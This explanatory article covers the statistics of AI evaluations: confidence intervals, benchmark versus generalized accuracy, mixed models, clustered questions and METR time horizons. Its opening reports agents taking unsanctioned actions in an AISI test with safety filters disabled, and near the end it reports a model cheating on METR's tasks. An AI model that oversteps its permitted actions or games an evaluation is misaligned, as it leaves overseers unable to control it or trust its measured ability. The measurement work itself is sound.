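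Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. Dividing 19 actions by 122 runs gives 0.16, which is the average number of actions per run, not a probability. Reading it as a 16% chance of misbehaviour would overstate the share of affected runs by nearly a factor of two. The 19 actions also aren't independent evidence, since an agent that has taken one unsanctioned step may well take another in the same run.

The 8.2% also combines results from very different models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the test involved seven models and both GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in one run, which leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5. The news site AlgeriaTech reports 43 Mythos 5 runs in total. If that unconfirmed figure is right, the results look like this.

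| Runs | Affected runs | Share | Chance of at least one affected run in 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 57% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 90% |
| The other six models | 1 of 79 | 1.3% | 12% |

The figures in the last column depend on the runs being independent, which is doubtful here. Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber-safety filters, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

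Five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action, but this is weak evidence that they never would. If the 79 other runs were split evenly among six models, each model had about 13, and 13 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 21%.

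## Is the benchmark itself the target, or a wider population of questions

Miller calculates the standard error by treating a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population, while other statisticians take only those questions as the target. The two choices give different error bars for the same data. In one set of coding results, the wider bar is typically about four times as wide as the narrower one.

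*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) names the two targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. If $x_i$ is again the model's average score on question $i$ over endless attempts, benchmark accuracy is the mean of the $n$ values of $x_i$, and generalized accuracy is $\mu$, the mean over the whole question population.

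### One score, two standard errors

The observed score estimates both. It misses benchmark accuracy only because of luck in particular attempts, since a rerun would use the same questions. It misses generalized accuracy for a second reason as well, which is that other questions might have been easier or harder. With $K$ attempts per question, Miller's two variance terms give

$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{nK}} \qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}}$$

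The first shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. The second never falls below $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x)/n}$.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the others. The model scores 50% on every run, so its benchmark accuracy has no sampling noise. For 100 problems, the percentage formula still gives a standard error of 5 points, which is right for a reader who wants to know how the model would do on 100 different problems.

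One model can therefore beat another reliably on a benchmark without good evidence that it would do so on other questions. Suppose that models A and B each get the same result every time they attempt a given question. A alone solves 20 of the benchmark's 200 questions and B alone solves 12, so A leads by 4 points on every run. But the paired 95% interval for the wider population of questions runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, so B might well be ahead on other questions.

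Real models behave in much the same way. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. The table shows the full widths of three 95% intervals, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Model | Score | For these 99 problems | All 495 attempts pooled | For new problems |
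|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

The pooled interval treats the attempts as 495 independent results and is wrong for either target. Across the models, it is typically twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and half as wide as it should be for new ones. In simulations based on three of the models, it contained generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time. The interval for the fixed problems, which is not meant for new ones, contained generalized accuracy only 12% to 48% of the time.

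Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 69.1% and Qwen-Plus 63.6%. Calculated from the printed variances, the 95% interval for that difference on these 99 problems is about 2.4 to 8.6 points, so Flash-Lite is better at them. Zhou and colleagues could not separate the two models for new problems. By the same calculation, nine of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard differ reliably on the 99 problems (one of them only just), while Zhou and colleagues could separate only three for new problems.

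Luck plays a small part in these scores because the models got about 80% of the problems either right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. Unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%, compared with 42% in Miller's case of evenly spread difficulty. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and luck would probably matter more at the higher temperatures common in studies of repeated attempts.

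The choice of target matters much less in some paired comparisons, where question difficulty largely cancels. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports that in paired comparisons the noise from generating answers is typically larger than the noise from sampling questions. In one example, two versions of a model trained from the same starting point were compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With one attempt per question, the standard error from sampling questions was about a sixth of the standard error from generating answers. An interval for the wider population, which includes both sources, is then only 1.4% wider than an interval for the benchmark itself, which includes only the noise from generating answers. With 36 attempts per question, the two standard errors are equal and the interval for the wider population is 41% wider.

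With only one attempt per question, an evaluator can calculate the interval for new questions but not the one for the fixed benchmark, because a single failure could be bad luck or a question that the model always fails. Zhou and colleagues suggest two or three attempts per question to distinguish the two.

### Which claim needs which target

Nobody in this debate thinks one target is always right. Ye considers the fixed benchmark the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed collection such as a bank of exam questions. When the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks, Ye uses the population. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* accepts the fixed target in far fewer cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or particular unsolved problems like P versus NP. It holds that most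 evaluations are meant to measure an underlying ability.

Ye and Miller disagree about comparisons of two models on the same problems, which Ye treats as a question about those problems and Miller as a question about the wider population. Miller's reading fits the usual reason for comparing models. People who consult a coding leaderboard want help with their own code, which isn't in the benchmark. Ye's reading suits a developer who reruns the same acceptance tests after each update and wants to know whether the pass rate on those tests has really dropped.

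Some evaluations have no wider population. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) discusses language models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study on a medical or scientific question. If a model has classified every abstract for one review and the correct classifications are available, the researchers have the complete population and sampling error does not apply. They do need an interval if they check a random subset of the abstracts to decide whether to trust the model with the rest. *LLM4SCREENLIT* therefore asks anyone who reports an interval to say which population it covers.

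When an evaluator saves money by asking only some of a benchmark's questions, the full benchmark is a real population rather than a hypothetical one. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès (2026) estimate a model's score on the full benchmark from a subset of its questions. They choose the questions adaptively, using other models' past results, and need up to five times fewer questions than a random subset would to reach the same precision.

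*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) shows what a claim about a wider population adds. The total error is the gap between the subset and the benchmark plus the gap between the benchmark and the population. Suppose that a benchmark has 500 questions, that a model always repeats its results and gets 80% of them right, and that the evaluator asks a random 250. The subset's score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{250}\left(1-\frac{250}{500}\right)} = 1.8 \text{ points}$$

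around the full benchmark's score. The factor in brackets is the finite-population correction, which reaches zero when the evaluator has asked everything. The full benchmark's score has its own standard error of 1.8 points around the population value. Together they come to 2.5 points, exactly what the percentage formula gives for 250 questions. The usual formula is therefore already an answer to the wider question, and it is too wide for the narrower one.

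### Ability, difficulty and a link function

NIST's report recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they mean. It also demonstrates another way to estimate generalized accuracy, using a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). Other fields have long used GLMMs, but few AI evaluators do.

In a simple version for right-or-wrong questions, every AI model $j$ has an ability $a_j$ and every question $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$. The chance of a correct answer should depend on the gap between them. The gap can be any number, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1, so a link function converts one into the other. The usual link is the logit, the logarithm of the odds:

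$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

If a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, but the same unit raises a 95% chance only to 98%.

The statistical model is called "mixed" because it treats question difficulties as random effects. Instead of leaving the difficulties unrelated, the analyst assumes they are random draws from a bell curve and estimates how spread out the curve is. This curve represents the question population. To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the probability of success over the whole curve, which isn't the same as taking the probability for a question of average difficulty. For example, if difficulties have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, an AI model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of average difficulty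 but a generalized accuracy of about 65%.

The gain in precision comes from using all the results together. Twenty-two models that attempt the same question all provide evidence about its difficulty, and a better estimate of that difficulty helps to separate each model's ability from the particular questions it was given. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK's AISI that extends this to nested data, such as repeated attempts at questions that are grouped by subject. The framework partially pools the estimates, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark, for example, also lowers the estimate for another.

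An analyst can add a random effect for anything else that might shift the results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) does this for leaderboards of AI agents. Each entry on these leaderboards combines a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions.

| Random effect | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| Task | a task that is harder for every agent |
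| Model | lasting differences in ability between models |
| Scaffold | a scaffold that helps every model equally |
| Task and model | one model's particular strength on one task |
| Task and scaffold | a task that suits one scaffold |
| Model and scaffold | a model that works unusually well with one scaffold |

The remainder is mostly random variation between attempts. Because these leaderboards rarely repeat a run, it also includes any effect specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task.

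Adding tasks averages out the effects that involve a task, but it doesn't reduce the model-and-scaffold effect in the last row of the table. Suppose that the models' abilities have a variance of 1 and that the model-and-scaffold effect also has a variance of 1. If the evaluator tests every model with the same two scaffolds, the share of the variance between models that reflects ability is at most $1/(1+1/2)$, or 67%, even with unlimited tasks. Hardy and colleagues call this share reliability. On the leaderboards they studied, it was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models inside them, and unlimited further tasks of the same kind would have added at most 0.097. So a claim about how good a model is needs a population of scaffolds as well as a population of questions. Hardy and colleagues also caution that good performance on new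 tasks resembling a benchmark doesn't establish that the benchmark represents real-world use.

### NIST's results on 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their GLMM in simulations and on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology, BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages.

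NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The general formula for the standard error gave much wider intervals than necessary for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid but the widest of the three methods. Averaging several attempts per question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. The accuracy estimates were similar. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus did on the LeetCode problems.

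The GLMM also shows how much a model's results vary between questions and between attempts at the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, the tested models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Compared with the fallacies task, results on the penguins task varied more between questions but less between attempts at the same question. Extra attempts at each question would therefore reduce uncertainty about performance on new penguin questions less than on new fallacy questions.

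The difficulty estimates can expose problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that either different questions are hard for people and language models, or the labels are wrong even for people.

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulty follows a bell curve, that success depends on ability minus difficulty, and that the questions are independent draws. NIST claims that a GLMM does better when it is "well specified", and notes that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. The bell curve is an obvious one to check. When the UK AI Security Institute fitted its models to GAIA, a benchmark for agents, success rates clustered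 at the extremes, with some tasks always solved and others never. The institute's *HiBayES* page reports that a version allowing for extra variation in success rates fitted better than the standard one. It also reports that, in a comparison of two AI models across several subjects, the framework found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests. For a plain comparison with plenty of data, a GLMM may change little.

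A GLMM accounts for questions that share a template only if the analyst identifies them by adding a random effect for the template. The clustered standard error likewise requires the analyst to label which questions share a template.

### Were the questions ever sampled?

Generalized accuracy assumes a population of questions, and the formulas assume that the benchmark's questions were drawn from it at random. For most benchmarks, neither the population nor the random draw literally exists. Zhou and colleagues used the newest public LeetCode problems at the time. They admit that this is closer to a census of one period than to a random sample, and they call the population interpretation an idealisation. Bean and colleagues found that few benchmarks used random sampling even for part of their questions, which suggests that non-random selection is normal.

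An interval for generalized accuracy estimates how much the score would change if the same process produced another batch of questions. That batch is hypothetical, but the estimate is useful because anyone who applies a benchmark score to new tasks already assumes that another batch would give a similar result. The calculation has to match how the questions were produced. If the designers wrote ten templates and filled in each one ten times, a new batch would mean ten new templates, and a calculation that draws 100 unrelated questions would describe a benchmark built in a different way.

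Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters in a case where the population really exists. GSM-Symbolic is a set of grade-school maths problems built from 250 templates, each of which generates many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematical language model attempt 20 versions of every template, giving a pool of 5,000 problems with known results. Qiu then repeatedly drew 100 problems from the pool, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same but using fewer and fewer templates.

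| Templates | Problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Equivalent independent problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 57 |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 13 |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row. It does not account for the templates, so with ten templates it missed the pool's true score about half the time. Two models tested on different ten-template draws could easily differ by 10 points by chance alone.

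The last column comes from the design effect, a standard quantity in survey statistics. Let $V$ be the number of problems per source, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two problems from the same source. The variance of the average score is larger than for independent problems by a factor of

$$1+(V-1)\rho$$

On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's median estimate of $\rho$ was 0.74. With $V=10$ the factor is $1 + 9 \times 0.74 = 7.66$, so 100 problems written from ten templates are equivalent to $100/7.66$, or about 13, independent problems. Writing more versions of the same ten templates would hardly help, because even unlimited versions would be equivalent to only $10/0.74$, or between 13 and 14, independent problems.

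The square root of 7.66 is 2.8, yet the standard deviation in the table grows by a factor of 3.5. Most of the difference comes from the first row. A draw of 100 templates out of 250 uses up a large share of the pool, so by the finite-population correction its score varies less than the formula expects. Once Qiu included that correction, the predicted factor was 3.49, against 3.52 measured on questions that had played no part in the estimate. (Those are medians over 20 ways of splitting the data. Single predictions were off by as much as 16%.)

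The obvious remedy is Miller's clustered standard error or a similar method. Qiu tried the equivalent method of resampling whole templates, which raised coverage from 51% to 85% with ten templates. Coverage was still too low because ten templates, divided among three difficulty levels, give little information about how much templates differ. Qiu also took $\rho$ from separate data and widened the usual interval by the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the three concentrated designs. The same correction was inadequate for pass@16, where coverage was as low as 76%.

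None of this matters to someone interested only in those 100 problems. Each problem had 16 attempts, so random variation between attempts gives a standard error of at most 1.25 points, whichever templates the problems came from.

Sharing a source sometimes matters less. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and for the 129 publicly submitted agents that Qiu analysed, the median correlation within a repository was about 0.035. At that value, 100 tasks in groups of ten would give about as much precision as 76 independent ones. Differences in difficulty between repositories seem to explain much of this correlation. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. If the 500 tasks were divided evenly among the 12 repositories, they would give only about as much precision as 200 independent tasks for a claim about new repositories, and an uneven division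 would give less.

The correlation also depends on the system under test. Among the SWE-bench agents, it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. The GSM-Symbolic estimate comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a much stronger model could have a very different value. On SWE-bench, public results from a few earlier agents were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one. Results from ten randomly chosen agents predicted the median increase in standard deviation for the others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from two or more repositories.

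Qiu warns that an accurate prediction from the formula does not prove that shared sources are the cause. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has no source labels, so he grouped its problems by subject and difficulty level and drew whole groups at random. The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. The correction also raised coverage from 58% to 95%, just as if the problems had shared templates. But the score varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels fixed, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage without the correction. The formula will fit any grouping that explains some of the variance. He therefore advises evaluators to fix the mix of subjects and difficulty before estimating $\rho$ for the sources that still vary.

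## How few test questions are too few for the usual formula

Most of the intervals described so far are the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula only when $n$ is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the formula is unsuitable for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions, where it usually makes error bars too narrow. They agree with Miller that evaluations need error bars and object only to how people calculate them.

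Small tests are common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a set of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million, and MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. Each AIME, an American mathematics exam that developers often give to language models, has 15 problems. Large benchmarks can also be divided into small categories. When Bowyer and colleagues wrote, FrontierMath had about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

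### A perfect score with no error bar

If a model answers all 20 questions in a test correctly, the usual standard error is zero, as in a safety test with no failures, so the 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals of both kinds in real results, on the 15 problems of an AIME and on a 20-question test in which an agent spells out strings of letters using a separate tool for each of the 26 letters.

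The usual formula can give an interval that looks normal but is too narrow. This does more harm than a limit above 100%, which an evaluator can cut off at 100%, or an interval of zero width, which most readers will distrust. The formula estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky score near 100% makes the standard error too small. The table gives the exact coverage of the usual 95% interval, calculated from the binomial distribution.

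| True accuracy | Coverage with 20 questions | Coverage with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.9% | 94.3% |
| 80% | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| 95% | 63.9% | 87.7% |

A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 20 questions right in 36% of tests, and each time the usual formula gives an interval that misses the true value. Twenty questions are enough for a model near 50%, but a hundred are too few for one near 95%, because it will get only about five wrong. The number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, is therefore a better guide than $n$. Bowyer and colleagues do not name a cutoff and say they worded their title to avoid implying one.

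### What the simulations found

To measure coverage more broadly, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes ($n$ = 3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000. They repeated the simulation five times, and the results barely changed.

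With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals missed the true accuracy in 7.5% of datasets instead of the intended 5%.

Much of this shortfall comes from scores of 0% and 100%, where the usual interval has zero width. When every true accuracy is equally likely, every number of correct answers from 0 to $n$ is equally likely too. A test of three questions then gives a score of 0% or 100% half the time, so the interval's coverage can't exceed 50%. At $n = 100$, those two scores make up only 2% of datasets, but they account for about 1.9 of the 2.5 percentage points of missing coverage. Using a better method for those two scores alone would fix most of the average error at that size. The remaining error is concentrated in scores near 0% and 100%, which are common when strong models take easy benchmarks or safety tests measure rare failures.

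The bootstrap also performed badly, even with 10,000 resamples of each dataset. If every answer is correct, every resample has a perfect score too, so the interval again has zero width. The t-distribution, which statistics courses often recommend for small samples, doesn't fix this, because it only replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier and the standard error is still zero.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions by letting the model's accuracy vary from one cluster to the next. Neither the simple standard error nor Miller's clustered one gave the right coverage in small tests. Qiu similarly found that resampling whole templates gave only 85% coverage with ten templates. But by the formula for the distribution Bowyer and colleagues used, two questions in the same cluster had an average correlation of about 0.6, much closer to Qiu's 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic than to his 0.035 for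 SWE-bench Verified. The usual methods should work better on benchmarks where questions in the same cluster are less correlated.

When two models answer the same questions, all the methods except the Bayesian ones had coverage well below the target at small $n$. The simulation was again harsher than ordinary practice, because it drew the two models' accuracies separately. They differed by 33 points on average, a gap large enough that people rarely need statistics to compare the models. When Bowyer and colleagues fixed the accuracies, Miller's paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one for equally good models, but less well for models that differed by 3 or 8 points.

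The usual formula doesn't apply directly to scores that aren't averages. One example is the $F_1$ score, which combines the share of a system's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases it catches. Evaluators often use the bootstrap for such scores, but in the simulations its intervals were again too narrow.

### The Wilson interval and the Beta posterior

Two other methods worked well for a single score. The first is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It includes every true accuracy $p$ for which the observed score would be unsurprising, in the sense of lying within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. The standard error comes from $p$ itself instead of from the observed score:

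$$|\hat{p}-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$. With $z = 1.96$, its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

The Wilson interval's centre lies between the observed score and 50%, and the second term under the square root keeps its width above zero when $\hat{p}$ is 0 or 1. For a model with a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy in 92.5% of repeated 20-question tests, compared with 63.9% for the usual interval. With 100 questions, the Wilson interval's coverage is 96.6%.

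The second method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which accuracies are plausible before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use the uniform prior, which treats all accuracies as equally plausible. If the model then answers $c$ of the $n$ questions correctly, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of that result, which is proportional to $p^c(1-p)^{n-c}$. The outcome is a standard distribution, the Beta posterior:

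$$p \mid c \;\sim\; \mathrm{Beta}(1+c,\; 1+n-c)$$

The range from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior and the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. (Many readers wrongly believe that this is what a confidence interval means.)

| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
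| 19 of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 76.2% to 98.8% |
| 80 of 100 | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 800 of 1,000 | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

The older Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but only by being wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of the two methods in the table.

Clustered or paired questions have no such simple formula. For these, the method draws 10,000 possible sets of accuracies and correlations from the prior, weights each set by how well it predicts the observed results, and takes the interval from the weighted sample. The slowest of these calculations took a fifth of a second.

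### How much depends on the prior

With a thousand questions, the choice of method makes almost no difference (see the last row of the table). Bowyer and colleagues accept this but argue that the better intervals are just as easy to compute, while the usual formula requires first judging whether $n$ is large enough.

A stronger objection is that their simulation draws the true accuracies from a uniform distribution, which is exactly what the Bayesian method assumes. This match guarantees that 95% credible intervals have an average coverage of 95% at every $n$. The Bayesian method's success in the main experiments is therefore no evidence that it would do well on real benchmarks, where accuracies aren't uniformly distributed.

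Bowyer and colleagues tested this by changing the distribution of true accuracies while keeping the uniform prior. Most accuracies were near 50% in one test, 83% in another and 17% in a third. The credible intervals for a single score became too wide, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as $n$ grew. Their coverage was generally at least as high as the usual formula's, and often better. Further tests with true accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95% gave similar results.

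The objection matters little for a single score, because the Wilson interval also performed well and needs no prior. It matters more for clustered questions, where only a Bayesian method reached the right coverage. That method also assumes a distribution for how similar results are within a cluster. The tests with other accuracies seem to have kept this second assumption true, so they don't show how the method would perform if it were false.

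### Three completions in ten, then six in ten

Some closely watched safety results rest on ten attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, describes The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10.

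Each of these results comes from 10 attempts at one task ($n = 1$, $K = 10$). The interval formulas still work with attempts in place of questions, but the resulting intervals apply only to the success rate on this simulation.

| Completions | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |

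Completions doubled from three in April to six in May, but chance could easily produce a difference that large. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups, assumes that the checkpoints are equally good. The nine completions would then be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, and a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time ($p \approx 0.37$).

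Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples. The Bayesian calculation, with a separate uniform prior for each checkpoint, gives a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher success rate. But separate priors treat two versions of one model as unrelated, which makes a large difference between them seem more plausible than it should. Neither calculation establishes whether the newer checkpoint is better. By the rule behind Miller's formula, an evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

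AISI had other evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had never completed it. Counting steps also uses more of the data than counting completions. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's charts show the best and worst run around each average. That range differs from a confidence interval because it tends to widen with more runs, while a confidence interval narrows.

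A single genuine completion shows that the model can carry out this attack under these conditions, however wide the interval is and however many further attempts fail. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again. At a success rate of 11%, the bottom of the Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, twenty independent attempts would include at least one success about 90% of the time.

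One completion doesn't show how the model would do against a different target. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access to them.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure depends on small numbers in a less obvious way. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts it would complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times each, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a logistic curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the success probability $p$ on a task that takes a person time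 $t$ follows a formula equivalent to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)$$

When $t = h$, the right-hand side is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

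METR estimates Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. With a slope this shallow, predicted success falls only from 50% on a 12-hour task to 40% on a 24-hour task, so a small error in the success rate becomes a large error in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 succeeded on 60% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, the same slope would put its 50% horizon at nearly 24 hours.

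METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. Taken alone, 31 independent tasks would measure a success rate near 50% with a standard error of up to 9 points. An error that large could nearly double or halve the estimated time horizon. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and METR says that none takes more than 30 hours.

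More attempts at the same tasks would help only a little. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples the roughly 80 task families, then the tasks within each family, then the attempts at each task, and refits the curve every time. A resample leaves out any particular family about 37% of the time. When the missing families contain the long tasks that the model failed, little remains to limit the estimated horizon, which can become very long. There are still plenty of shorter tasks to set the lower limit. The intervals for the strongest models therefore extend much further up than down, as in these figures, which Metavert took from METR's data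 file.

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 6.4 | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | 17.4 | 8.5 to 55.1 |

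These figures include METR's March correction, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR had estimated 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 in January and initially about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. Metavert found no new horizon on METR's page between 8 May and early October. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but got no robust figure because the model cheated.

METR described the set of tasks as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

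Adding long tasks can make time-horizon estimates more precise. When METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

A handful of tasks can still change the result a lot. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to a little over 7. METR traces almost all of that drop to RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. The shape of the curve matters too. When METR replaced the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the failures on these tasks lowered the horizon because a logistic curve allows for very few failures on easy tasks, so even a few make the fitted slope shallower and push the 50% point further out.

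The width of the intervals also affects comparisons between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially even though the second model is obviously more capable. A reply from METR's side accepts that the intervals are large, but holds that differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. That is plausible, since an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon. Miller recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. But METR resamples separately for each model, so its published intervals can't show how much of the uncertainty cancels when two models are compared. METR could resample the same task families for both models and report an interval for the ratio of their horizons.

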